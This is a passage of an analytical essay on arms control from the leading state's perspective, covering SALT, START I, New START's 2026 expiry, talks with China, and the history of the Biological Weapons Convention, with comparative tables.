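The agreement was a better bargain for the United States than it looked. It did not cover heavy bombers, and the United States had roughly three times as many of them as the Soviet Union. Nor did it limit the number of warheads a missile could carry. The United States had deployed its first MIRVs on land missiles in 1970 and on submarine missiles in 1971. A single American submarine with 16 Poseidon missiles could carry about 160 warheads, which exceeded the combined total that 100 of the older Soviet missiles could carry. Cameron dates the first Soviet MIRVs to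 1974 on land and 1979 at sea.

The United States also had no plans to add launchers during the five years of the agreement, so the freeze did not reduce the number it would build. The Soviet Union had added launchers by the hundred in the late 1960s. If it would have continued at close to that rate, the freeze was a large relative gain for the United States. If the Soviet programme was nearly complete, the agreement mostly matched what Moscow already planned to do. Without better Soviet documents, historians can only guess where Soviet plans fell between these two possibilities.

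Both governments had proposed a ban on MIRVs in 1970, each in a form that the other was sure to refuse. The American version required inspectors on Soviet soil. The Soviet version let testing continue, which would have allowed Soviet engineers to catch up on a technology the Americans had already tested. Leaving MIRVs out of the 1972 agreement suited the United States at the time, but its lead in land-based MIRVs lasted only from 1970 to 1974. Schelling later criticised the result because, with launchers frozen and warheads increasing, each side had more warheads to aim at a fixed number of silos, which made a first strike more tempting.

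### Nitze's charge that SALT favoured Moscow

The best-known critic at the time was Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary who had taken part in the talks. He objected to the Soviet advantage in throw weight, the payload a missile can lift. Soviet land-based missiles were larger than American ones and could in time carry more warheads. In February 1974 American officials wrote that this advantage had been strategically meaningless, but that MIRVs could turn it into a counterforce threat. Nitze made his case publicly in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1976, warning that SALT was producing a "one-sided instability" that could let the Soviet Union win both militarily and politically if deterrence failed.

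Nitze saw correctly that the American lead in MIRVs would fade while the Soviet lead in throw weight might last. His argument also had political force, because voters could easily see that Moscow's total of 2,358 was higher than Washington's 1,710. In 1972 the Senate had asked that any future treaty set equal levels for the two sides. The two governments signed SALT II in 1979, but the Senate never approved it. The treaty set equal totals but let Moscow keep 308 heavy missiles of a kind the United States did not have.

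Nitze's warning looks weaker when one counts all warheads, not just those on land. The table gives the American estimates for 1980 that Cameron cites. The bomber shares are what remains after subtracting the other shares.

| Share of strategic warheads, 1980 | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| On land missiles | 75% | 24% |
| On submarine missiles | 20% | 50% |
| On bombers | 5% | 26% |

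If either side could destroy nine-tenths of the other's land missiles and nothing else, the Soviet Union would lose about 68 per cent of its warheads and the United States about 22 per cent. So even with equal skill at destroying silos, the United States threatened about three times as large a share of its opponent's force. The real difference was probably greater, because the American navy could also track and attack Soviet submarines.

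The Soviet Union did not yet have equal skill either. Historians later learned from Soviet sources that its engineers had struggled to make MIRVs accurate enough to destroy silos. American analysts estimated that as many as 650 Soviet land missiles could survive an American first strike. In fact, by 1979 the Soviet Union had strengthened its silos only enough for about 300 to survive. Nitze was worried about a quarter of the American warheads and a Soviet ability that was years away, though in 1976 he could not have known it was that far off.

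### What each side wanted from START

Ronald Reagan took office in 1981 opposed to SALT II and promised reductions where SALT had only set ceilings. The new negotiations were called the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START). In May 1982 he proposed that each side cut its missile warheads by at least a third, to equal levels, and keep no more than half of those on land. The Soviet Union had most of its warheads on land and would have had to rebuild much of its force, while the United States was already close to the proposed mix.

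Officials on both sides understood this. An internal Soviet analysis of a later American offer with the same aim concluded that it would destroy the structure of the Soviet forces at great expense and leave the American structure untouched. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, privately told Reagan, "We want to affect their force structure."

Moscow, by contrast, first sought to limit weapons in which the United States led or would soon lead. In 1982 it proposed banning long-range cruise missiles, which fly low and accurately to their targets, and limiting each side to four to six of its newest class of missile submarine. The next table follows Cameron's comparison of the positions in 1985 with the treaty that Mikhail Gorbachev and George H. W. Bush signed in July 1991.

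| Subject | American position, 1985 | Soviet position, 1985 | START I, 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence and space weapons | No new limits | New limits as a condition of any cuts | No new limits |
| Heavy land missiles | Cut more than other weapons | Treat like other weapons | Cut by half |
| Cruise missiles on aircraft | Allow | Ban those with a range over 600 km | Allowed under generous counting rules |
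| Cruise missiles at sea | No limits | Ban those with a range over 600 km | High limits outside the treaty, with no inspection |
| Mobile land missiles | Ban | Allow | Allowed, with limits on movement |

Moscow came close to its original position only on mobile missiles, which it wanted because they were harder to hit. Even there, the treaty confined launchers to areas of five square kilometres for daily use and required notice before they dispersed. These rules made the missiles easier to count but also easier to find, an example of the trade-off between inspection and safety that Coe and Vaynman describe.

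### The limits in START I

START I gave each side the same numbers.

| Weapons | Limit for each side |
|---|---|
| Long-range missiles and heavy bombers | 1,600 |
| All warheads, under the treaty's counting rules | 6,000 |
| Warheads on land and submarine missiles | 4,900 |
| Warheads on mobile land missiles | 1,100 |
| Warheads on heavy land missiles | 1,540 |

The last limit applied in practice only to the Soviet Union, which had to cut its heavy SS-18 missiles, each carrying ten warheads, from 308 to 154. The treaty also banned new types of heavy missile and any increase in the throw weight of existing ones. It set no separate limit on submarine warheads and no limit on accuracy, so the United States could move more of its warheads to sea and put them on the Trident II, a submarine missile accurate enough to threaten silos.

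The counting rules for bombers also favoured the United States. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it carried. Each of the first 150 American bombers with cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, though a B-52 could carry 20. Those 150 aircraft could therefore carry 3,000 warheads but use only 1,500 of the American allowance. The Soviet Union got a similar discount, with up to 180 bombers counted as eight warheads each though they could carry 16. But Soviet analysts expected their country to deploy only about 1,600 such missiles in all, because it could not afford to fill the allowance.

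The Soviet analysts calculated that the United States could deploy more than 8,300 warheads under the treaty and the Soviet Union about 7,400. American officials thought the difference would be larger, with up to 9,500 American warheads and about 7,000 Soviet ones. Crowe said he was not sure he could explain why Moscow had accepted the counting rule for bombers.

Cameron concludes that the United States used START to shift the nuclear balance in its favour. The treaty cut the weapons that Washington feared most and left the accurate American ones largely alone. His strongest evidence is what American officials said to one another in private, where they had no reason to exaggerate their success. General Colin Powell, who succeeded Crowe, came close to the same view in public when he told senators that better weapons would let the United States threaten about as many targets as before with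 the smaller force.

The talks may also have helped Reagan get weapons that Congress would otherwise have refused. In December 1982 the House voted to cut production money for the MX, a land missile that could carry up to twelve accurate warheads. A commission under Brent Scowcroft then recommended a package of 100 MX missiles, a small mobile missile and serious arms reductions. Enough members of Congress accepted a reduced version, and got mostly cosmetic changes to the American negotiating position in return. Without arms control, the United States might therefore have built fewer missiles than it officially planned, and perhaps fewer than it built while negotiating.

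### START as shared stability

Many still hold the older view that START I made both sides safer. Cameron gives the example of Michael Krepon, who treats the treaty as part of the high point of arms control in his history of the subject. START I was the first agreement to make major cuts in long-range weapons, and its preamble commits both parties to "strategic stability", meaning that neither has much reason to strike first or engage in an arms race.

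On this view, the heavy missiles were dangerous. Each SS-18 put ten warheads in one silo, which made it useful for a first strike but also an attractive target for one. In a crisis, Soviet leaders would have been under pressure to fire the missiles before they lost them. Some experts in the Soviet foreign ministry agreed, and welcomed the cuts as a way to move Soviet forces towards mobile missiles, submarines and bombers.

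Cameron accepts that stability was a reason to cut the SS-18, but objects that START applied this principle only to Soviet weapons. The American Trident II and cruise missiles also threatened silos, and the Soviet Union depended on silos far more than the United States did. Schelling and Halperin had wanted to restrain accurate weapons and missile defences on both sides, which in the 1980s was closer to the Soviet position than to the American one.

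The two readings are compatible to some extent. Having fewer SS-18s reduced one cause of a hasty Soviet launch, which benefited both countries, but the United States remained free to improve its missiles' accuracy, which left another cause in place. A leading state can gain both relatively and absolutely from the same clause. The treaty's inspections and data exchanges also helped both sides, and probably helped the United States more, since the Soviet Union had been more secretive.

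### The effect of Soviet weakness

Another objection is that the Soviet Union was failing, so the United States would have come out ahead with or without a treaty. Cameron himself says that Washington won because it could hold out longer, and that Moscow conceded more as its economy worsened. By the summer of 1991, Gorbachev was in a hurry to settle the last points before the G7 summit in London, where he hoped for financial aid.

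Soviet weakness explains the later concessions better than the earlier ones. Gorbachev agreed to halve the heavy missiles in October 1986 and accepted a limit of 1,540 warheads on them in 1987, before the worst of the economic decline. He wanted to spend less on the arms race even then, but he also thought that small advantages in nuclear weapons did not matter once each side could destroy the other. He hoped that the Americans would make concessions in return, and later complained to the Secretary of State, James Baker, that theirs amounted to "sunflower seeds". In 1989, when the economy had become a much more urgent problem, he stopped insisting on limits to missile defence.

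Even so, START probably did not cause most of the later reductions in the Russian arsenal. The Soviet Union broke up five months after the signing. Russia could not afford to build new missiles at the old rate, and the factory that had built the SS-18 was in Ukraine, now a separate country. Russia would have retired many of its missiles without START. The United States was also making cuts that no treaty required. In September 1991, Bush took nuclear cruise missiles off ships and submarines in daily service.

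START turned a temporary Soviet weakness into rules that lasted until December 2009. Its ban on new heavy missiles may have mattered most. Around the time the ban lapsed, Russia began work on the Sarmat, a heavy missile to replace the SS-18. The timing is only suggestive evidence that START had been holding Russia back, because Russia also had more money by then and its old missiles were wearing out.

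### The American exit from the ABM Treaty

In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, under the withdrawal clause that officials had insisted on in 1972. The exit took effect in June 2002. Bush said the country needed defences against terrorists and hostile states that might acquire long-range missiles. The treaty allowed only one missile-defence site and banned a defence of the whole country.

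The United States has since deployed 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California. They are meant to stop a small attack, such as one from North Korea, and could not stop a large Russian one. Leaving the treaty therefore gave the United States a limited defence against a new threat but did not suddenly make it superior to Russia.

In return, Washington lost what remained of START II, a 1993 agreement that would have suited it even better than START I. START II would have eliminated all heavy land-based missiles and all land-based missiles with multiple warheads, while permitting multiple warheads at sea. Putin abandoned it in response to the American exit from the ABM Treaty. START II was already in trouble, since Russia had tied its approval to the ABM Treaty and the agreement had never come into force, so Washington lost only a chance of those limits. Putin still agreed in 2002 to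 reduce each side's deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. The greater harm to Washington may have come later. In 2018 Putin presented several new Russian weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a gliding warhead, as an answer to American missile defences. Some of them might have appeared anyway, but the exit gave their supporters in Moscow a good argument.

### New START and its end

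New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It restricted only offensive nuclear weapons, counted each bomber as one warhead, and set no limits on accuracy, so Cameron sees it as a continuation of the American terms of the 1980s. The treaty's inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation but said it would keep to the numerical limits.

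New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep its main limits for another year if the United States did the same. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) says Trump turned the offer down, while Russian accounts say he never answered it. For a time there were reports of an informal understanding. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast recorded that week, mention a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. By October, according to Kommersant, the two countries had no arms control treaties, tacit arrangements or talks on new ones, for the first time since the 1970s. Only some older agreements on avoiding accidents and misunderstandings remained.

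The months since then are the closest thing to a direct look at the no-regime baseline. On the American side, most of the visible steps have been preparations:

- The Air Force said in February that it was ready to put more warheads on its 400 Minuteman III land missiles, which carry one each, and to make all 76 of its B-52 bombers able to carry nuclear weapons again, if ordered. According to Kommersant's *США готовы установить дополнительные ядерные боеголовки на ракеты Minuteman III*, 30 of the bombers had been converted to conventional use.
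- On 3 March it tested a Minuteman III with more than one unarmed re-entry vehicle, as Defense Daily's *Two Re-Entry Vehicles Featured In Latest Minuteman III Test, AFGSC Says* reported.
- The Navy could reopen four missile tubes on each of its 14 Ohio-class submarines. Il Giornale's *Gli Usa rialzano lo scudo atomico* puts the capacity of a Trident missile at up to eight warheads, so the 56 tubes could hold at most 448.

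In late October, Kyle Balzer was still arguing in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* (2026) that the administration would be right to add warheads, which suggests that the main decisions lay ahead. According to Il Giornale, Russia had chosen in February to stay within the old limits on deployed warheads. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát* reported that on 20 October the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called for urgent talks and described the lack of a treaty as extremely dangerous.

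Ten months is too short a time to conclude that New START had not been holding either country back. Some of the Minuteman missiles need new parts before they can carry several warheads, and without inspections a modest Russian increase might not yet be public. The little evidence available suggests that the limits constrained the United States more than its officials now want. The treaty had required the United States to keep missile tubes empty and bombers out of nuclear service, and the US government was the one that declined to extend the limits.

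The United States also has stored warheads it could deploy. In February 2026 it had about 1,770 deployed warheads and 1,930 in storage, according to Topwar's *Ядерный арсенал США, 2026 год*, a Russian summary of an estimate by Hans Kristensen and colleagues. Russia could respond by deploying more of its own. In January 2025 it had about 1,720 deployed warheads and 2,590 in storage, according to the Stockholm institute, although many of the stored warheads were for shorter-range weapons. If both countries deploy the warheads they have in storage, the United States may have more deployed warheads without improving its position against Russia.

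### China and the three-way talks

Washington refuses a limit with Russia alone mainly because of China. Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, cites a 2025 Pentagon assessment that projected 1,000 Chinese warheads by the end of the decade. A two-sided treaty would hold the United States level with Russia while China's arsenal grew.

How much this matters depends on what American weapons are for. To retaliate against China, the United States needs enough warheads that would survive an attack, and the hundreds it has at sea are already sufficient. Counterforce, which means targeting an enemy's nuclear weapons, requires far more. China has built over 300 new missile silos in recent years, and aiming two warheads at each would take more than 600, or about two-fifths of the number New START allowed. That limit is too low for an American government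 that wants to threaten Russian and Chinese silos at the same time, but it may be high enough for one that only wants to deter both countries.

On 19 November 2026, Trump met Xi and Putin in Shenzhen, the three-way meeting he had wanted. They declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they gave no timetable and announced no arms control negotiations. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply. The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, promised officials would stay in contact.

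Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, calls the declaration useful but far from enough. He points out that the five recognised nuclear powers have had a formal dialogue since 2010 without any tangible result on arms control. The number of parties could also grow, because Moscow wants any future talks to take British and French weapons into account. According to VietNamNet, France announced in March that it would enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size.

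China has consistently refused three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. Kimball proposes that all five powers first freeze the size of their forces while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START. A freeze would stop the Chinese build-up that worries Washington, so Beijing is likely to reject it, much as Moscow rejected American proposals in the early Cold War that would have preserved American superiority. China would more easily accept an equal ceiling, but a high one would let it go on building for years, and a low one would require the United States to give up a large part of its arsenal.

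## The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972

The missile treaties limited weapons that both Washington and Moscow wanted to keep. In November 1969, about a week after the first missile talks opened, Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons entirely, without asking for anything in return. The United States would stop making them and destroy the ones it had. The treaty banning them came more than two years later. By then the leading state had already renounced these weapons, so the treaty required very little further change from it.

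### The American arsenal in 1969

The United States had worked on biological weapons since the Second World War. *Biological warfare*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that by the late 1960s the Army had two lethal bacteria, three microbes meant to incapacitate, and two toxins, and had loaded them into bomblets and spray tanks.

The American biological weapons force was still small. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), a secret report for the president's advisers, put the cost of the biological programme at $36.4 million a year, most of it for research, compared with $172 million for chemical weapons. The military had only eight aircraft devices for spraying germs and no missiles to carry them. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Nixon that the stocks came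 to pounds, not tons.

American officials could not be sure they were ahead, because they knew little about the Soviet programme. But they had a tested arsenal and far more nuclear weapons than any country except the Soviet Union.

### Why Nixon gave it up

Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review in April 1969 because he expected growing criticism of the germ and chemical programmes (Wampler, 2001, *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*). Thousands of sheep had died in Utah the year before, after the Army tested nerve gas nearby, and American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

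The review found little military reason to keep biological weapons. In October, National Security Council staff wrote that the lethal ones had "no clearly defined military utility". Their effects were hard to predict or confine. They would add little to the destruction in a nuclear war, and they worked too slowly to be much use in a smaller war. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, thought that the disease from an attack might take two weeks to incubate and that retaliation in kind would take another two.

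The Joint Chiefs were the main dissenters. *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni 2014) reprints the minutes of the 18 November meeting at which Wheeler defended the weapons as cheap insurance. He said the plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could start production within 30 days but would take two to three years to reopen if the government closed it. Later in the meeting he conceded that the Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones.

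Laird wanted to separate biological weapons from chemical weapons, which he considered necessary for deterrence. He complained that opponents of biological warfare also attacked chemical weapons. Giving up biological weapons would therefore help protect the chemical programme, which the Pentagon valued more.

Nixon announced the decision on 25 November and extended it to toxins in February 1970. He saw its political value, and Wampler reports that the day after the announcement he had Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved it. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled him explaining that the country did not need biological weapons to deter a biological attack, because "we'll nuke 'em" if anyone used them.

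*A Farewell to Germs* (Tucker, 2002) examines the factors behind Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons. Their relative importance is hard to judge because most of them favored the same choice, but a comparison with chemical weapons offers a rough test. The public was at least as angry about chemical weapons, yet Nixon kept them and promised only not to use them first. The main difference was that his advisers thought nerve gas would be useful in a European war and doubted that biological weapons would be useful anywhere. Domestic politics explains why the review took place in 1969, but military doubts probably explain why Nixon gave up biological weapons and kept chemical ones.

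### The argument about cheap weapons

A powerful state may have another reason to want germ weapons banned. Suppose a nuclear power can already destroy all 100 of an enemy's cities, while a small state can destroy none of its opponent's. If both acquire germs that could devastate ten cities, the nuclear power is no more dangerous, but the small state has become a serious threat. If both obey a ban, the nuclear power loses no destructive capacity and keeps its superiority. Washington feared the spread of nuclear weapons because of the same "power-equalizing" effect, though germs cost much less.

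Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government on arms control, reached this conclusion early. He has recalled visiting Fort Detrick, the Army's germ laboratory, in 1963 and hearing an officer praise biological weapons as much cheaper than nuclear ones. Meselson thought the last thing the United States should do was pioneer a cheap way of killing large numbers of people, since others would copy it. In 1969 he sent studies to Kissinger, a former Harvard colleague.

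The argument had little visible effect on the official review. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group knew the facts behind it, and wrote that states with even a limited industrial base could acquire crude germ or chemical weapons at no great expense. But it did not list this among its reasons for giving up lethal germs, which were that the weapons were hard to control, the country did not need them to deter a germ attack, and keeping them would limit American flexibility in arms control. The argument also applied to chemical weapons, which Egypt had recently used in Yemen, but Nixon kept those. At most, the argument supported a decision that military doubts and politics had already made easy.

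The argument is still good, but only if the leader has another weapon that does the same job and weaker states do not. The ban must also influence those weaker states, although the ones that most want a cheap weapon have the most reason to cheat. The ban offers no relative gain against a rival with its own large nuclear arsenal, which in 1969 meant the Soviet Union.

Nuclear weapons are also an imperfect deterrent to germ attack. The National Security Council staff thought that a secret germ attack might kill many Americans without the government identifying the attacker, or even realising there had been an attack. Nuclear weapons cannot deter an enemy who expects to remain unknown, but germ weapons could not have done so either, so this weakness was no reason to keep them.

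### What the treaty banned

Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone and submitted a draft in July 1969. The Soviet Union at first insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together, but dropped this demand in March 1971. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975.

Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful or protective justification. They may not own weapons designed to deliver these agents or help anyone else get either, and they had nine months after the treaty came into force to destroy any they held. The treaty has no end date, and a party can withdraw on three months' notice. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it has the same rules for every country.

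The final text was weaker than the British draft in several ways.

| Subject | British draft, 1969 | Convention, 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Use in war | Banned | Left to the Geneva Protocol of 1925 |
| Research aimed at making weapons | Banned | Not mentioned |
| Routine inspections | None | None |
| Complaints | Investigation under UN auspices | Complaint to the Security Council |

The Soviet Union could veto any Security Council investigation of itself. The US Interdepartmental Political-Military Group had identified the larger problem in 1969, when it warned that the United States could not detect violations with its own intelligence alone, and that accepting one treaty without inspections would make it harder to refuse others.

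Washington accepted the treaty anyway, largely because it had already given up the weapons. The group reasoned that if the United States kept only a research programme, the treaty would not make it less safe and might inhibit other countries. The chance of Soviet cheating was a poor reason to refuse to sign, since Moscow could build the same weapons without a treaty.

### What the Soviet Union did

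The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official copies, and it broke the treaty on an enormous scale. It had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s. In the early 1970s, while negotiating and signing the ban, its leaders approved a new programme that would use genetic engineering. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, an organisation founded in 1974 that posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines.

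Drawing on Communist Party papers and interviews with Soviet scientists, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas estimated in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) that around 60,000 people worked for the programme at its peak and that it cost billions of roubles. Ken Alibek, who ran a Biopreparat plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan before he moved to the United States, said that the plant could make 300 tons of anthrax in less than a year of wartime mobilisation. By contrast, the American stock that Nixon gave up included a little over 200 pounds of anthrax, according to Wampler.

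In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised the outbreak with Moscow in 1980 but could not prove where the spores had come from. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, thought for years that the Soviet explanation might be true. In 1992 and 1993 he led a team that visited the city and mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and farm animals had died farther along the same line. The team estimated that less than a gram of spores could have caused the outbreak.

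The main proof of the wider programme came from people inside it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. The American and British governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four sites. Boris Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the leak. Early in 1992 he admitted that the programme had continued, and in April he ordered it closed. In May he told a Russian newspaper that the military had caused the outbreak.

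Russia agreed that September to let American and British experts visit more sites, but it never opened its main military laboratories to them, and the arrangement collapsed in the mid-1990s. Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that neither Western government ever obtained clear evidence that the whole programme had ended. Russian officials have since resumed denying that the programme existed.

Soviet leaders may have thought that the Americans were cheating as well. Wampler notes that in 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept a small stock of germs and toxins in defiance of Nixon's order. He thinks such revelations were probably one motive for the Soviet programme, but they cannot explain why it began, since Biopreparat was already at work by 1975. An earlier American deception may have mattered more. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff reported in 2000 that American intelligence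 had used double agents to convince Moscow that the Americans still had a secret programme. If so, Washington undermined its own renunciation. Soviet scientists who wanted money for modern biology also had reasons to exaggerate the threat.

### Whether the United States lost anything it wanted

The United States lost a weapon that nearly all of Nixon's advisers considered useless. It saved only part of the $36.4 million a year, because defensive research continued. It also lost the option of restarting production quickly, which was worth more than the weapon. Kissinger's notes for an October meeting, published as the State Department's *Talking Points Prepared for the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, assume that the country could quickly resume making germs if it kept the existing plant ready. Instead, the government turned Pine Bluff's germ facilities over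 to civilian research.

The United States may also have lost knowledge. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group had warned that American scientists would learn less from purely defensive research and that the danger of technological surprise would increase. Pasechnik's account of the Soviet programme was such a surprise. A larger American programme might have prepared Western scientists better for what he described, but it would not have shown them what was happening inside Soviet laboratories.

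Nixon's decision caused these losses. The treaty only made them a little harder to reverse, because a later president who wanted the weapons back would have had to withdraw from it publicly.

### Whether the treaty gave Moscow cover

The treaty helped Moscow hide its programme. It allowed any amount of protective research and provided for no inspections, so a government could describe a weapons laboratory as a vaccine institute. Some Western officials probably also worried less about germ weapons once Moscow had promised to give them up.

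Without the treaty, however, the Soviet Union would still have had its old programme, its new interest in genetic engineering and its habit of secrecy. The United States would still have had no germ weapons, because Nixon had already given them up. Moscow's advantage in germ weapons therefore came from continuing after Washington stopped. That advantage was also of doubtful value. Leitenberg and Zilinskas conclude that the weapons added nothing to Soviet security, and American nuclear forces could have answered any large attack.

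The ban later gave Western governments some leverage. When Pasechnik defected, they could accuse Gorbachev of breaking a treaty at a time when he badly wanted their trust. Without the treaty, they could only have complained about a legal weapons programme. The leverage came nearly 20 years late, though, and depended on a defector and on Soviet weakness. The formal complaints procedure played no part. Russia became the first government to take a complaint to the Security Council under the convention in 2022, when it accused the United States of military biological work in Ukraine. The council rejected its call for an investigation, with only Russia and China in favour.

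### Whether the ban slowed other states

The cheap-weapon argument depends most on how weaker states behaved, and their record is mixed. Iraq signed the convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991. By then it had filled more than 150 bombs and 25 missile warheads with germs or toxins. South Africa was a full party when it started its own secret programme in the 1980s. In the 1990s American officials suspected about a dozen countries of having programmes of some kind.

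A dozen countries is still few compared with the number that could have made germ weapons. In 1969 the National Security Council staff thought that virtually any industrial nation could make them, and biotechnology has become much cheaper since. The convention now has nearly 190 parties, and no government openly claims to have such weapons. An army that hides its germ weapons cannot easily train with them or threaten anyone with them, so a small state gets less of the deterrence that might have made them attractive.

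The convention deserves only part of the credit. Germ weapons are unreliable for every army, and many governments would have rejected them without a treaty, for the same reasons as Nixon. The American renunciation may also have had more influence than the treaty. If the strongest military power had kept building and testing germ weapons, other governments might have decided they were worth having, and could have copied its methods. No one has measured these effects separately. Together, the renunciation and the ban probably reduced the number of programmes modestly, which helped the United States more than most countries because it had the least need of a cheap weapon.

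### The American rejection of inspections in 2001

After the Soviet and Iraqi revelations, the convention's parties spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to add inspections. The draft would have required governments to declare their main biodefence laboratories and certain other facilities, and to accept visits to them. It also provided for investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the administration of George W. Bush rejected the draft. According to Wampler, its stated reasons were doubts that the protocol could verify compliance, and concern for American biodefence work and companies' confidential information.

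In 1969 American officials had objected that the British draft lacked inspections, and now they objected to the inspections on offer. The two positions are compatible if inspections would reveal a lot about honest countries but little about cheats. The United States had the largest biotechnology industry and large biodefence programmes, so it had more to expose than any other country. This was an acute case of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. That September the *New York Times* revealed secret American projects that included building a small production plant and a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. Officials called the work defensive, but inspectors might not have accepted that description.

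The doubts about verification had some basis too. The same equipment can grow germs for vaccines or for weapons, and a country that cheats can destroy its stock and later regrow it from a small sample. UN inspectors in Iraq had far greater powers than the protocol offered, yet they needed four years to get Iraq to admit that it had made biological weapons. They succeeded partly by showing that Iraq could not account for tons of imported material for growing bacteria. The American and British experts who visited Biopreparat in 1991 also came away convinced that the sites had done weapons work, although their hosts had tried to hide it. Inspections under the protocol would probably have missed a careful cheat some of the time, but made a large programme riskier and more expensive to hide.

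Whether Washington was right to refuse the draft depends on how much visitors would have learned from its laboratories, which outsiders cannot judge. The draft let governments control much of what visitors saw, which helped protect secrets but made the visits less useful. In September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Such a system would still need data from laboratories that governments and companies have reasons to keep closed.

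## What the historical cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the historical cases from the leading state's point of view. That state is the United States, except in the row for Britain. The table measures gains and losses against a baseline of no regime, and the last column shows the level of confidence in both.

| Case | Absolute result | Relative result | Left unregulated | How compliance was checked | How sure |
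|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922: United States | Gain, in money or in a smaller Japanese fleet | Loss if Congress would have paid for a race, otherwise probably a gain | Numbers of smaller warships | Governments reported their new ships | Low |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922: Britain | Gain in money, but loss of an ally | Gain on the United States if Congress would have paid, otherwise a loss | Numbers of smaller warships | Governments reported their new ships | Low |
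| Baruch Plan, 1946 | None | None | Everything, since the plan failed | No system existed | High |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Small gain | Small gain over states without the bomb | Underground tests | Each side's own detectors | Low |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Gain | Gain over states without the bomb, none over the Soviet Union | Arsenals of the five nuclear powers | International inspectors | Fairly high on direction, low on size |
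| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Small gain, as insurance | Gain if Moscow would have built more, otherwise little change | Research and some testing | Satellites and other national means | Moderate |
| Interim Agreement, 1972 | Doubtful, since warheads multiplied | Gain if Moscow would have kept adding launchers | Bombers, accuracy, warheads per missile | Satellites and other national means | Low |
| START I, 1991 | Gain | Gain | Accuracy, missile defence | Inspections, data exchange, satellites | Fairly high on the terms, moderate on their effect |
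| New START, 2010 | Gain, mainly in information | Little change against Russia | Accuracy, missile defence, China's arsenal | Inspections until 2020, satellites | Low |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Small gain | Small gain over weaker states, perhaps a small loss to the Soviet Union | Protective research | No inspections | Low |

The United States gained in absolute terms more often than in relative terms. A relative gain is fairly certain only for the Non-Proliferation Treaty and START I. In most of the doubtful cases, whether it gained depends on what Congress or Moscow would have built without a treaty.

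### Five conditions and the cases against them

Five conditions recur in the cases where the leading state gained from regulation. Its rivals expected to lose an unrestricted race, the parties could count the items being limited, the rules left the leader's strengths unrestricted, newcomers faced high entry costs, and the leader could withdraw. At least one case counts against each condition.

Japan accepted a smaller fleet in 1922 because it expected to do worse in an arms race. Stalin expected to catch up, so he did not have that reason to accept the Baruch Plan. The Interim Agreement is the exception, since the Soviet Union was already ahead in launchers when it signed a freeze on them that did not limit American bombers or multiple warheads. A confident rival may therefore sign if the two sides care about different weapons.

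Counting matters because a leader that cannot detect cheating may be the only one to comply. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists clear lines among the factors that make arms control more likely to succeed. The naval treaty had clear lines, but ships were easier to count than to weigh. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, cite findings that one Japanese cruiser was 20 per cent larger than announced and that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. They also list two American aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons, which exceeded the limit of 33,000.

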